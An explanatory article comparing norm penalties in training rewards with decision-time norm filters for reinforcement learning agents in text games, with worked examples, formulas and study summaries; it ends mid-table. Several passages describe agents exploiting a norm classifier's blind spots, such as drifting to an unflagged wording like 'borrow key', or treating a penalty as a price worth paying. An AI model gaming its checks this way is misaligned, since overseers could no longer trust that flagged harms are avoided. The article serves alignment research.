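# Norm penalties in training and norm filters at decision time for acting agents

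## Norm models, agents and the places where a norm model can act

A norm model is a learned classifier that scores how far an action, usually described in text, breaks a social or moral norm. Researchers attach norm models to software agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), because such agents can learn to steal, lie and use violence when doing so earns reward. A norm model can act during training or at decision time. During training, its scores can reduce the agent's reward, so that the agent learns to expect less reward from breaking a norm. At decision time, the scores can remove flagged actions from the agent's options or make them less likely, without changing the reward. Much of the evidence on which approach is better comes from text adventure games, where every action is already a line of text that a classifier can score.

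### One theft, two designs

Suppose an agent playing such a game reaches a guardroom. A key hangs from a sleeping guard's belt, and a treasure worth points lies behind a locked door further on. One of the agent's available commands is "steal key".

The agent is the program that reads the game's text, issues a command and adjusts itself based on what happens. Its policy is the learned rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The task reward is the score the environment gives for progress, regardless of norms. In this game, the treasure earns a large reward but stealing the key earns none, so the agent needs some way to credit the theft with the treasure that comes later. Many agents do this with a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a situation. They then pick each command at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its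 Q-value, so a command whose Q-value is even modestly higher than the others is usually chosen. After enough games in which the stolen key led to the treasure, "steal key" has a high Q-value and the agent steals nearly every time.

A norm model that flags "steal key" can be added in two ways. In the first design, a norm penalty, the training program subtracts a penalty from the reward each time the agent steals. The Q-value of stealing drops because it now estimates points minus penalties, but if the penalty is small relative to the treasure, the agent's behavior may not change. In the second design, a norm filter, the reward stays the same. The filter bans or down-weights the command when the agent chooses, however many points the agent expects from it, and the agent has to try something else, such as looking for another door.

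Commercial games often contain such conflicts. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, reproduce a passage from the 1980s game *Zork I* in which the player breaks into a house and takes its contents. Once he is in the kitchen, the game awards points but the moral label is negative. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, examined expert solutions to 25 games of this type and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

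### Three arrangements, and a muddle of names

A filter can go on before the agent learns or after, which makes three arrangements in all.

A norm penalty uses the norm model to change the reward during training, so the agent can run without the norm model afterwards. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding −0.5 to the reward for every flagged action. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) instead multiplies the task reward by the norm model's score, so a gain from a flagged action can turn into a loss. However, if a theft earns no immediate task reward, as with the guard's key, the product is zero and there is no immediate penalty.

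A filter present in training stays on when the agent is in use. The main method in the Jiminy Cricket paper uses such a filter, which subtracts so much from the Q-value of any flagged action that the action is effectively banned. The agent therefore seldom commits a flagged theft during training and gains little experience of what such thefts lead to.

A filter added after training acts on a policy that learned without it. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) first train an agent for points alone, then blend its action probabilities with a second set derived from norm classifiers, using an adjustable weight. The underlying policy still favours a theft that earns points, and only the blending makes the agent less likely to commit it.

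Ammanabrolu and colleagues apply the norm model earlier than any of these, before the agent starts learning the game. Their agent, GALAD, uses a small language model to propose candidate commands. The norm model weights the examples used to train that language model, which makes the language model less likely to propose harmful commands. The effect is most like that of a soft filter present while the agent trains, except that the norm model no longer runs by then.

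The terms used in the literature do not match these distinctions. "Policy shaping", the usual term for changing action choice directly, covers both kinds of filter. Mujtaba and colleagues class earlier filters as "training-time methods" because the agent must be trained with them. A reader who takes "training-time" to mean "in the reward" will misread the comparison. The same paper uses "harm penalty" for an amount subtracted from the Q-value, not from the reward. Al Nahian and colleagues describe their agents as learning from two reward signals, but one of their three versions learns from the task reward alone and only re-ranks the available actions.

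| Arrangement | Verdict changes the reward? | Norm model on while the agent learns? | Norm model on in use? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Reward shaping |
| Filter present in training | No | Yes | Yes | Policy shaping, artificial conscience, "training-time" method |
| Filter added after training | No | No | Yes | Test-time policy shaping |

### Three norm models

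Three classifiers recur in this work. Each has a respectable accuracy on text like its own training data and a less certain one elsewhere.

The oldest of these norm models was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run for decades in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not, so the boys' names label the behaviour. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips of 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns and trained a classifier on half of them. Their best version, built on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty human participants labelled 81.8% correctly. The model's accuracy fell to 74.1% on plot outlines from a 1928 writers' manual and to 65.0% on summaries of science fiction stories.

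Those two lower figures matter more for agents, because agents mostly deal with text unlike the children's comic. They are easy to miss because the 2021 agent paper reports that the classifier scored 83% and 85% on new kinds of text without further training, whereas in the 2019 results it reached that range only after extra training on the new text. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) has since raised the score on the comic itself to 94.05%. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier got only 62.46% of the same sentences right, so the norm model has learned more than the difference between positive and negative wording.

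The second norm model is RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, trained on a dataset called ETHICS. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the dataset, which contains more than 130,000 examples across five branches of ethics. The relevant branch here is commonsense morality, with about 21,000 first-person accounts written by paid crowdworkers or taken from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The classifier predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he or she did. RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on the ordinary test. On a harder test, from which the researchers had removed examples that could be classified from superficial cues, it scored 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

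In the Jiminy Cricket experiments, this model's only input was the command, with "I" added in front and a full stop at the end. "I steal key." is easy to classify, but players of text games more often type "take key", and "I take key." doesn't show whose key it is.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues also tested the classifier on commands generated within the games. It ranked a random immoral command above a random acceptable one 72.5% of the time, against 50% for chance. They set the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of acceptable commands. These two figures imply that it caught at most about 80% of the immoral commands (0.725 divided by 0.9) and may have caught far fewer. The rest are missed violations, meaning norm-breaking actions that the norm model passes as acceptable.

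Delphi is the largest of the three. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements that includes the commonsense part of ETHICS. Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of unseen examples. It handles small changes of context better than its rivals. For example, it labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that the judgements come mainly from educated white Americans, and reports cultural insensitivity and pervasive biases. GALAD uses Delphi as its norm model.

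All three figures are dated. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, already found GPT-4 much better on ETHICS than earlier models, so the 63.4% from a 2021 experiment is a poor guide to what a norm model could do now. The datasets have stayed in use longer than the classifiers, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still tests models on both ETHICS and the Norm Bank.

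### Two test worlds

Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventures from the 1980s company Infocom. A team of students learned the company's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every line where something morally relevant happens. Each mark records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2, and trespassing or rudeness a 1. Failed attempts are marked one degree lower, so a failed attempt to steal the guard's key would be a 1. The labels are for evaluation, and the agent does not normally see them. Some runs use an oracle, a stand-in norm model that reads the correct labels and so makes no mistakes. These runs help to separate the faults of a design from the faults of a classifier.

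The benchmark reports two main numbers. Immorality is the sum of the degrees of all harmful actions towards others in one playthrough, averaged over games and starting points. Percent Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent collects:

Percent Completion = 100 × (agent's score − score at the start) / (maximum score − score at the start)

The formula includes the starting score because the agent starts at five different places in each game, from the opening to 80% of the way through an expert's solution. If it always started at the opening, an agent that got stuck early would see only the first few scenes. Relative Immorality is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, which adjusts for the extra harm an agent may have to do to get further.

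Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. But they shared a rulebook that ignores context, so breaking into a house is bad whatever came before. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments with the preceding 15 turns of play. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time and with the complete label only 24% of the time. The GALAD experiments therefore count only good and bad, not degrees. Small differences in Immorality probably deserve some caution.

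MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues built in 2023, is larger and simpler to play. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 annotated scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing the safeguards on language models. The agent picks from a list of choices instead of composing commands. The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, along with measures of power-seeking and of harm to other characters' well-being. Thirty games are reserved for testing, though Mujtaba and colleagues used only ten to save computing time. The other games are available for training, so researchers can fit norm models to the benchmark's own labels. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. Training on the benchmark's own labels gave their norm models an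 advantage that the ETHICS classifier lacked in Jiminy Cricket.

MACHIAVELLI measures violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose average is set to 100, so a score of 80 means a fifth fewer violations than random play. A score of 100 does not indicate good behavior, because a random player sometimes kills and steals by chance. Points are a percentage of all the points a game offers. MACHIAVELLI's violation scores and Jiminy Cricket's Immorality scores use different units, so scores can be compared only within one benchmark.

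### What the choice turns on

Four questions decide between a penalty, a filter and some mixture of them.

1. At the same task score, which arrangement leaves fewer violations? An agent that does nothing breaks few norms, so a low count means little by itself.

2. What does the policy keep when someone switches the norm model off? A norm that the policy still follows at that point is an internalized norm. The agent with the guard's key may have learned to leave it alone, or it may only have been stopped each time.

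3. How easily can the norms change later? Communities disagree about norms and revise them, and retraining an agent costs time and money.

4. Which arrangement rewards the agent for finding the classifier's mistakes? If "steal key" is flagged and "borrow key" is not, learning may drift towards the second wording with the same result for the guard. Optimization pressure is the degree to which selection or learning favours actions that the norm model wrongly passes, and a penalty and a filter need not create the same amount of it.

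## A worked example of how a penalty and a filter differ

A norm penalty and a norm filter can produce exactly the same behavior when the agent has only one decision to make. The reason for this also explains why they produce different behavior once one decision leads to another.

### One decision

Suppose the whole game is a single command. The agent stands in front of the sleeping guard, steals the key or walks away, and the game ends. Suppose also that training starts from an existing policy, the base policy, and discourages the agent from drifting far from it, as is common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures the drift: it is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Training then maximizes

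average task reward − β × (KL divergence from the base policy)

where a larger β holds the agent closer to the base policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that the best policy under this objective has a simple form. Each option keeps its base probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their formula covers whole pieces of text. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) gives the version for one action in one situation, where r is the task reward and ∝ means "proportional to":

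task-trained policy ∝ base policy × exp(r/β)

Now add a norm penalty. Let c be the norm model's verdict (1 for a flagged action, 0 otherwise) and λ the size of the penalty. The reward becomes r − λc, so

penalized policy ∝ base policy × exp((r − λc)/β)

The exponential of a difference splits into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). The base policy times the first factor is just the task-trained policy again, which leaves

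penalized policy ∝ task-trained policy × exp(−λc/β)

This last line describes a filter that takes a finished policy that learned only from points, multiplies the probability of every flagged action by exp(−λ/β), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the base policy steals half the time, stealing earns 3 points, walking away earns 1, and β is 1. The task-trained agent steals 88% of the time. Training with a penalty λ of 3 for stealing reduces this to 27%. A filter that multiplies the 88% by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the same 27%. As λ grows, the probability of stealing approaches zero under both methods, so a ban is the limit of a very large penalty. Korbak and colleagues describe such a ban for a chatbot that must never swear. Any text containing a curse gets probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative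 probabilities.

The text-game agents that choose each command with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value fit the same pattern, with a uniform base policy and a β of 1. If there is only one decision, a command's Q-value equals its reward, so subtracting 3 from either has the same effect.

The match is between ideal results, though, and real training only approximates them, so two procedures with the same optimum can still produce different agents. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that several rounds of training, each starting from the result of the last, have the same optimum as one round with a smaller β. In its experiments, the two procedures behaved alike on the learned reward used in training, but the repeated rounds did significantly better on the true reward.

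### The road and the room

The agent now has two decisions to make. At a fork, it can take a long road that pays 7 points or a shortcut to a room, where stealing a key pays 10 and turning back pays 2. Taking the shortcut breaks no norm, and the norm model makes no mistakes, so it flags only the theft. We assume that the agent has learned the value of each option correctly and always picks the highest. The numbers are made up, and the example gives no evidence of how often real games have this structure.

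An agent that learns from the task reward alone takes the shortcut and steals, for 10 points.

A filter added after training doesn't change that agent's estimates. At the fork, the shortcut still has a value of 10 and the road a value of 7, and the filter flags neither, so the agent takes the shortcut. In the room, the filter blocks the theft. The agent turns back with 2 points, 5 fewer than it would have received by taking the road.

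If the filter is present in training, the agent never gets the 10 points. It learns that the room gives 2 points, so it takes the road.

The effect of a penalty depends on its size. With a penalty of 2, stealing is worth 8 to the agent, which still beats the road, so it steals. With a penalty of 4, stealing is worth 6 and the agent takes the road. But if the same agent started in the room, it would still steal, because turning back is worth only 2. With a penalty of 9, stealing is worth 1, so the agent turns back even when it starts in the room.

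| Arrangement | Choice at the fork | Choice if it starts in the room | Task points from the fork | Thefts from the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Shortcut | Steals | 10 | 1 |
| Filter added after training | Shortcut | Turns back | 2 | 0 |
| Filter present in training | Road | Turns back | 7 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 | Shortcut | Steals | 10 | 1 |
| Penalty of 4 | Road | Steals | 7 | 0 |
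| Penalty of 9 | Road | Turns back | 7 | 0 |

The filters give these results while they are on; what remains after someone removes them is a matter for experiment.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to prove that adding a filter after Q-learning does not always give the best rule-abiding policy. In that version, the unrestricted agent earns 3 points by an unsafe path, the same agent with a filter added afterwards earns 1, and an agent that learned with the restriction earns 2.

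They also tested the idea on lane changes on a simulated highway, with hand-written rules about safe gaps, keeping right and not changing lanes too often. The agent with a filter added afterwards did worst, staying in its starting lane in every training run. The agent that had learned with the rules obeyed all of them and drove close to its desired speed. This is only one driving task, but it suggests that a filter can block an agent outside the room example too.

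One line of the table needs a qualification, because whether a filter present in training sends the agent down the road depends on how the agent learns. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates the value of the shortcut using the highest Q-value in the room, whether or not the filter would allow that action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that the solution to this learning rule is the same as if there were no filter. So if the agent ever learns that stealing yields 10, perhaps because a weak filter lets a few thefts through, it can keep choosing the shortcut and being stopped. A strict ban from the first game avoids this only because the agent never finds out. A learning rule based on the actions the agent actually carried out does take account of the filter at later steps. Kalweit and colleagues get the same effect by restricting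 the Q-learning update to permitted actions in the next situation.

### Why the match breaks

The one-decision result still holds for a whole playthrough if the agent makes a single choice among complete routes. The three routes here are the road, the shortcut with the theft, and the shortcut with the turn back. Suppose the base policy takes each equally often and β is 1. After training for points, the agent takes the theft route about 95% of the time, the road about 5%, and almost never turns back. If the theft route is banned and the probabilities of the other two are rescaled, the agent takes the road more than 99% of the time. Penalized training approaches the same probabilities as the penalty grows.

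A filter on single actions applies its rescaling only inside the room. By then, 95% of the playthroughs have taken the shortcut, and all of those end with 2 points. The filter does nothing at the fork because it scores each action by itself, and no action there is one it would flag. A penalty lowers the value of the theft, and training then lowers the value of the earlier choices that led to it.

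So the difference isn't really about training versus decision time. A method that acts only at decision time could also send the agent down the road, provided it had an estimate of what comes later. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, built such a method for language models that outsiders cannot retrain. It runs several copies of an agent in parallel, and at each step it updates the weight of each copy:

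new weight = old weight × exp(V(now) − V(before) + r/β)

Here r is the reward from the previous step, and V summarizes the rewards the unmodified agent can expect from that point on, counting high totals much more heavily than low ones. The method discards copies with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. In the road example, V for the room is about 9.3 when theft is allowed and 1.3 when it is banned, compared with 7 for the road. A filter on the present action does not have these values.

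On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, Hwang and colleagues' method overtook a standard reinforcement learning method once it had enough computing power at decision time. However, they used it to raise task rewards and did not test norms. Running spare copies of the agent and discarding the bad ones also requires a simulator, because discarding an agent that has really stolen the guard's key does not undo the theft.

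### A price and a prohibition

In the road example, a penalty above 3 points (10 − 7) makes the agent prefer the road, but it takes a penalty above 8 points (10 − 2) to make the agent turn back in the room. Between 3 and 8 points, the agent leaves the key alone only because the road is a better option.

The agent could easily end up in the room anyway. The road might be closed, or the game might start there, as Jiminy Cricket starts its agents at several points in each game. An agent that chooses in proportion to the exponential of its Q-values will also sometimes enter by chance. With a penalty of 4, the road is worth 7 and the shortcut 6, so the agent takes the shortcut in about 27% of games, and once in the room it steals 98% of the time.

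A moderate penalty therefore works as a price. *Prices and Sanctions*, a 1984 article by the legal economist Robert Cooter, defines a price as what people pay for doing something permitted and a sanction as what they suffer for doing something forbidden. The website Living Economics summarizes the difference this way: a person's costs jump suddenly when they cross into forbidden territory, while prices involve no such jump. Some people nevertheless treat a sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of getting caught.

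A reinforcement learning agent treats every penalty this way because it learns only from a sum of points. If the norm model catches only four thefts in five, a penalty of 9 lowers the agent's total by 7.2 on average. That is less than 8, so the agent in the room steals again. Averaging also weakens the prohibition across games. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that an agent trained on its average result can offset a bad game with good ones.

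OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the same problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. OpenAI's remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it. This is better than guessing the fine, but it would not produce a prohibition in the road example. A program that raised the penalty until the thefts stopped would settle just above 3, because the agent would then never enter the room and there would be no thefts to count.

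A large enough penalty amounts to a prohibition. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), if any policy complies with the norms, there is some weight on the norm penalty for which every optimal policy puts compliance first. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the term "ethical embedding" for a reward built with such a weight. Finding that weight is hard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) requires a penalty large enough that, in every situation, the Q-value of an unsafe action falls below that of a safe one. In this example, a penalty of 9 meets that requirement, but a penalty of 4 does not.

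*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a sufficient penalty in games where the agent must reach a goal without ending in an unsafe state. The formula multiplies the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a step by the longest time a game can be expected to take, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. Long games and games of chance therefore need larger penalties. A penalty that prevents theft in one game may be too small in another, where the agent will still steal if the gain outweighs the penalty. Designers rarely know the quantities in the formula, so the method estimates the penalty from the agent's own value estimates as it learns. Choosing an enormous penalty instead makes the agent take longer to learn.

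Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for any non-negotiable requirement. One reason they give is that there may be no penalty that hits a given target. In their simplest example, every penalty below 1 leaves the requirement ignored, and every penalty above 1 overshoots it and greatly reduces performance. The lane-change experiment shows a similar pattern. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 sets of penalty weights, and each produced either a fast car with many violations or a slow one with few. This objection is weaker for a norm that allows no violations, since overshooting is impossible and a large enough weight exists whenever compliance is possible.

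Their point about accountability applies more directly. A developer who lowers a penalty from 9 to 4 appears to be tuning a setting, and a test that always starts at the fork would show 7 points and no thefts both times. If the rule were "no thefts, wherever the agent starts", relaxing it would be visible. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit softer preferences, and some norms are of this kind. For example, a designer might reasonably let an agent be rude when enough depends on it, and training with a penalty is then the right choice.

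## The case for penalties in the training reward

The main argument for a norm penalty is that, as in the road example, a large enough penalty for the theft also teaches the agent to avoid the shortcut. Supporters also argue that a penalty can be applied after an action's consequences are known, that repeated play averages out a norm model's random mistakes, and that the finished agent needs no norm model.

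### How the penalty gets back to the fork

Every step of training has the same order. The agent acts, the game returns some text and perhaps some points, and the norm model scores the action. The training program subtracts the penalty from the points and updates the Q-value. In the simplest form of Q-learning, ignoring the discount that makes later rewards count for less, the update is

new Q = old Q + step size × (task reward − λc + highest Q in the next situation − old Q)

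where c is again the norm model's verdict and λ the size of the penalty. The term for the next situation carries a penalty back to earlier actions.

Suppose the agent has already learned from points alone that stealing the key is worth 10, turning back 2, and taking the long road 7. The designer now adds a penalty of 9 and sets the step size to 0.5. The agent always picks the action with the highest value.

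| Playthrough | Value of the shortcut at the start | Value of stealing at the start | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Takes the shortcut, steals |
| 2 | 10 | 5.5 | Takes the shortcut, steals |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.25 | Takes the shortcut, steals |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.125 | Takes the road |

The first theft lowers only the value of stealing. The value of the shortcut starts to fall in the second playthrough, when the agent enters the room again and the update uses the lower value of what it can do there. By the fourth playthrough the agent avoids the shortcut, although the norm model never flagged it.

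After stealing three times, the agent has still not quite learned this. Stealing has a value of 2.125, compared with 2 for turning back, so if the next game started in the room, the agent would steal once more before it learned to turn back.

### Late verdicts and noisy verdicts

A filter has to judge a command before its consequences are known. "Pull lever" looks harmless even if the lever will flood a cellar with people in it. A penalty comes after the action, so the norm model can evaluate the game's reply as well as the command. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage of changing the reward, because the consequences sometimes decide whether an action was immoral. But their experiment did not use this advantage with a learned norm model, because their classifier received only the command.

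Suppose the game describes the theft in one of three wordings, chosen at random, and a noisy norm model flags only two of them. A filter that bans flagged wordings lets the theft through a third of the time. A training penalty of 15 for each flagged theft subtracts 10 points per theft on average, which makes stealing worth 0. Turning back is worth 2, so the trained agent never steals, whichever wording comes up.

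Al Nahian and colleagues used a similar set-up. Crowdworkers wrote three descriptions of each action, and the game drew one at random at every step. In a game about a bank robbery, the agents with norm scores in their reward kept almost entirely to the acceptable route, while the agent that used the scores only to re-rank its actions behaved less consistently. They attribute this to the classifier scoring some wordings wrongly, so that the same action moved up the ranking one time and down the next.

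However, averaging helps only with mistakes that vary. One of the reward-trained agents learned a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable actions when the researchers gave it a fixed set of wordings, some of which the classifier labelled the wrong way round. An agent can even learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

Penalties also save computation. A penalty needs verdicts only during training, one per step, on the action the agent took. A filter needs a verdict on every available action at every choice for as long as the agent is in use, which is partly why Mujtaba and colleagues chose a small classifier. They object that a penalty moves the computation to retraining, which took several hours for each agent and game in their experiments.

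### Adding and multiplying

The update above adds the norm signal to the task reward. Al Nahian and colleagues multiplied instead, and tried two versions:

reward = task reward × acceptable score

reward = task reward × (acceptable score − unacceptable score)

The two scores are the classifier's raw outputs for its two labels. One advantage of multiplying is that the penalty grows with the gain, so the designer doesn't need to know how the game awards points. A fixed penalty of 0.5 matters a great deal if a theft earns 1 point, but hardly at all if it earns 100.

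When a rule multiplies the task reward, though, a step with no task reward gets no norm signal, and later rewards do not make up for it. In the guardroom, the agent steals the key for 0 points, opens the door for 0 and takes the treasure for 10. Suppose the second rule multiplies the reward for the theft by −0.5 and the rewards for the other two actions by 0.5. The agent receives 0, 0 and 5, the same as if it had found the key on the floor. An additive penalty of 4 gives −4, 0 and 10, so the theft lowers the total from 10 to 6.

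The same gap affects good deeds. In a post office game, the agents trained on multiplied rewards almost never helped customers. The paper suggests that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost points, but helping earned no points, so by these formulas it earned no norm reward either. The second rule could also backfire where a game deducts points. A negative task reward times a negative score is positive, so the agent would gain from a flagged action that the game penalizes.

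### Why the penalty must not be refundable

Reward shaping, the usual name for adding terms to a reward, originally had a different purpose. Designers wanted hints that would speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learned to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

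F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

In the proof, each move adds the discounted potential Φ of the new situation and subtracts the potential of the old one, so the potentials of all the situations between the first and the last cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for a playthrough of T steps as its ordinary total plus γ^T Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). The agent has no control over the first situation. The term for the last one vanishes in an endless game with a discount below 1 and bounded potentials, or in a finite game if every ending has potential zero. Every policy's total then shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

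The designer of a norm penalty does not want this guarantee. Suppose a designer gives every situation in which the agent holds stolen goods a potential of −9, and every other situation, including the end of the game, a potential of 0. Ignoring the discount, the agent loses 9 points when it steals the key and gets them back when the game ends, because the potential returns to 0. The net penalty for the theft is zero, so the agent will learn to steal. If the designer leaves out the 9 points returned at the end, the term no longer meets the theorem's conditions and works as an ordinary penalty.

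*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a related result by Eric Wiewiora from 2003. For simple Q-learning with a table of values, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as using those potentials as the agent's initial Q-values. A norm expressed this way would make the agent tend to avoid some situations at first, but that tendency would fade with experience.

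Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potentials are the only additions, apart from rescaling the reward, that leave the optimal behavior unchanged in every possible environment. Other additions may still leave it unchanged in a particular game. In the road example, a penalty of 2 is not a potential, but the agent still steals. So a norm penalty must not be a potential, and it must be large enough to change what the agent does.

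Without the guarantee, an agent may find a profitable loop, repeating the same actions to keep collecting the added reward. Potentials rule out such loops, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to terms of other forms. Pure penalties carry little risk of this, since each repeated violation brings another penalty. Bonuses for good deeds are riskier, because an agent might repeatedly help the same man across the street to collect more reward.

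### A limit in place of a weight

The constrained version of the penalty works like OpenAI's adjustable fine for the self-driving car. Training maximizes the expected task reward subject to a limit d on expected violations, and a program adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, as it goes:

new λ = max(0, old λ + rate × (violations − d))

The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

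Suppose that in the road example the limit is 0.1 thefts per game, the rate is 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent adapts fully after each change. The agent steals in the first four games, which raises λ to 3.6. The road is the better choice when λ is above 3, so the thefts stop and λ falls by 0.1 per game. Once λ drops below 3, the agent steals again and λ rises by 0.9. From then on the agent steals in one game out of ten. The limit holds on average, although no fixed λ would give this agent a theft rate of 0.1.

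Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, applied this method to moral text games. They call subtracting a fixed amount from an action's Q-value "myopic" because the amount depends only on that action. A slightly immoral act may lead to more reward and less harm overall, and a harmless one may lead to a situation where most of the options are bad. They compare the first case to breaking a traffic rule to avoid an accident. Someone who thinks certain acts are always forbidden will not accept that trade, but for norms that allow it, the agent needs an estimate of future harm.

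The agent has a separate "moral network" that learns to predict the harm that follows from an action, the way a Q-value predicts reward. A multiplier sets how much these predictions affect policy updates during training. The penalty is part of the training objective and leaves the task reward unchanged. Like a penalty in the reward, it makes later harm count against the earlier choices that led to it.

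Li and colleagues trained on Jiminy Cricket games, in eight parallel copies for up to 15,000 steps, with three random seeds per method. The harm signal came from the benchmark's human labels, reduced to 0 or 1, so the experiments say nothing about how the method copes with a classifier's mistakes. They report the results as learning curves:

- Against the same agent without a constraint, on *Zork I*, *Suspect* and *Witness*, a multiplier starting at 10 substantially reduced immorality. The game score stayed the same on *Suspect*, while the unconstrained agent could score higher on the other two.
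- Against the Jiminy Cricket filter with perfect labels, on *Zork I*, *Seastalker* and *Witness*, the choice between 5 and 10 mattered less. Changing the filter's fixed strength from 5 to 10 changed immorality more than changing the multiplier's starting value did.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks. The two agents use different learning algorithms, so the steadier result may not come from the adjustable multiplier, λ. The multiplier also may not have changed much during training. At its initial rate of 0.0001, λ would rise by 1.5 if violations exceeded the limit by one unit at each of the 15,000 steps, so a run that started at 10 may well have ended near 10.

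### Language models trained on moral rewards

Most recent work on moral rewards uses language models as the agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a small model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, a player therefore scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

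One of their rewards is an additive norm penalty in the sense used here. The model receives its points from the game, minus 3 if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. A written rule determines when the penalty applies, so the norm model is in effect an oracle. After 1,000 training episodes against an opponent that copies the model's last move, the model learned to avoid the forbidden defection. Across the five runs it cooperated and defected about equally often, so it still pursued points where the norm allowed. A model trained on the penalty alone learned to cooperate almost everywhere, which the rule did not require.

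Tennant and colleagues also trained models to earn points for the first 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for the next 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish strategy during training, and in later tests they played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

To test whether the training transferred, the researchers gave the models four other two-player games with new names for the two actions. Models trained on the penalty alone almost always followed the norm. Models trained to maximize the two players' combined points cooperated in every game, including one where defecting would have produced more for both, so they had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total. Models trained on points and penalty together, the combination that matters most for an agent with a task, fell further short of the moral ideal in the new games than models trained on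 a purely moral reward. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, the models' behavior changed, which suggests that part of what they learned was tied to the words.

Results on transfer beyond such games are mixed. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) repeated the training with larger models. The models were tested on 200 questions from the ETHICS dataset and on 30 short stories with four choices each, scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. The table compares untrained models with models trained on points plus a moral reward for actions.

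| Model | Fault score, untrained | Fault score, trained | ETHICS accuracy, untrained | ETHICS accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.048 | 0.035 | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.050 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.086 | 0.065 | 62.5% | 63.0% |

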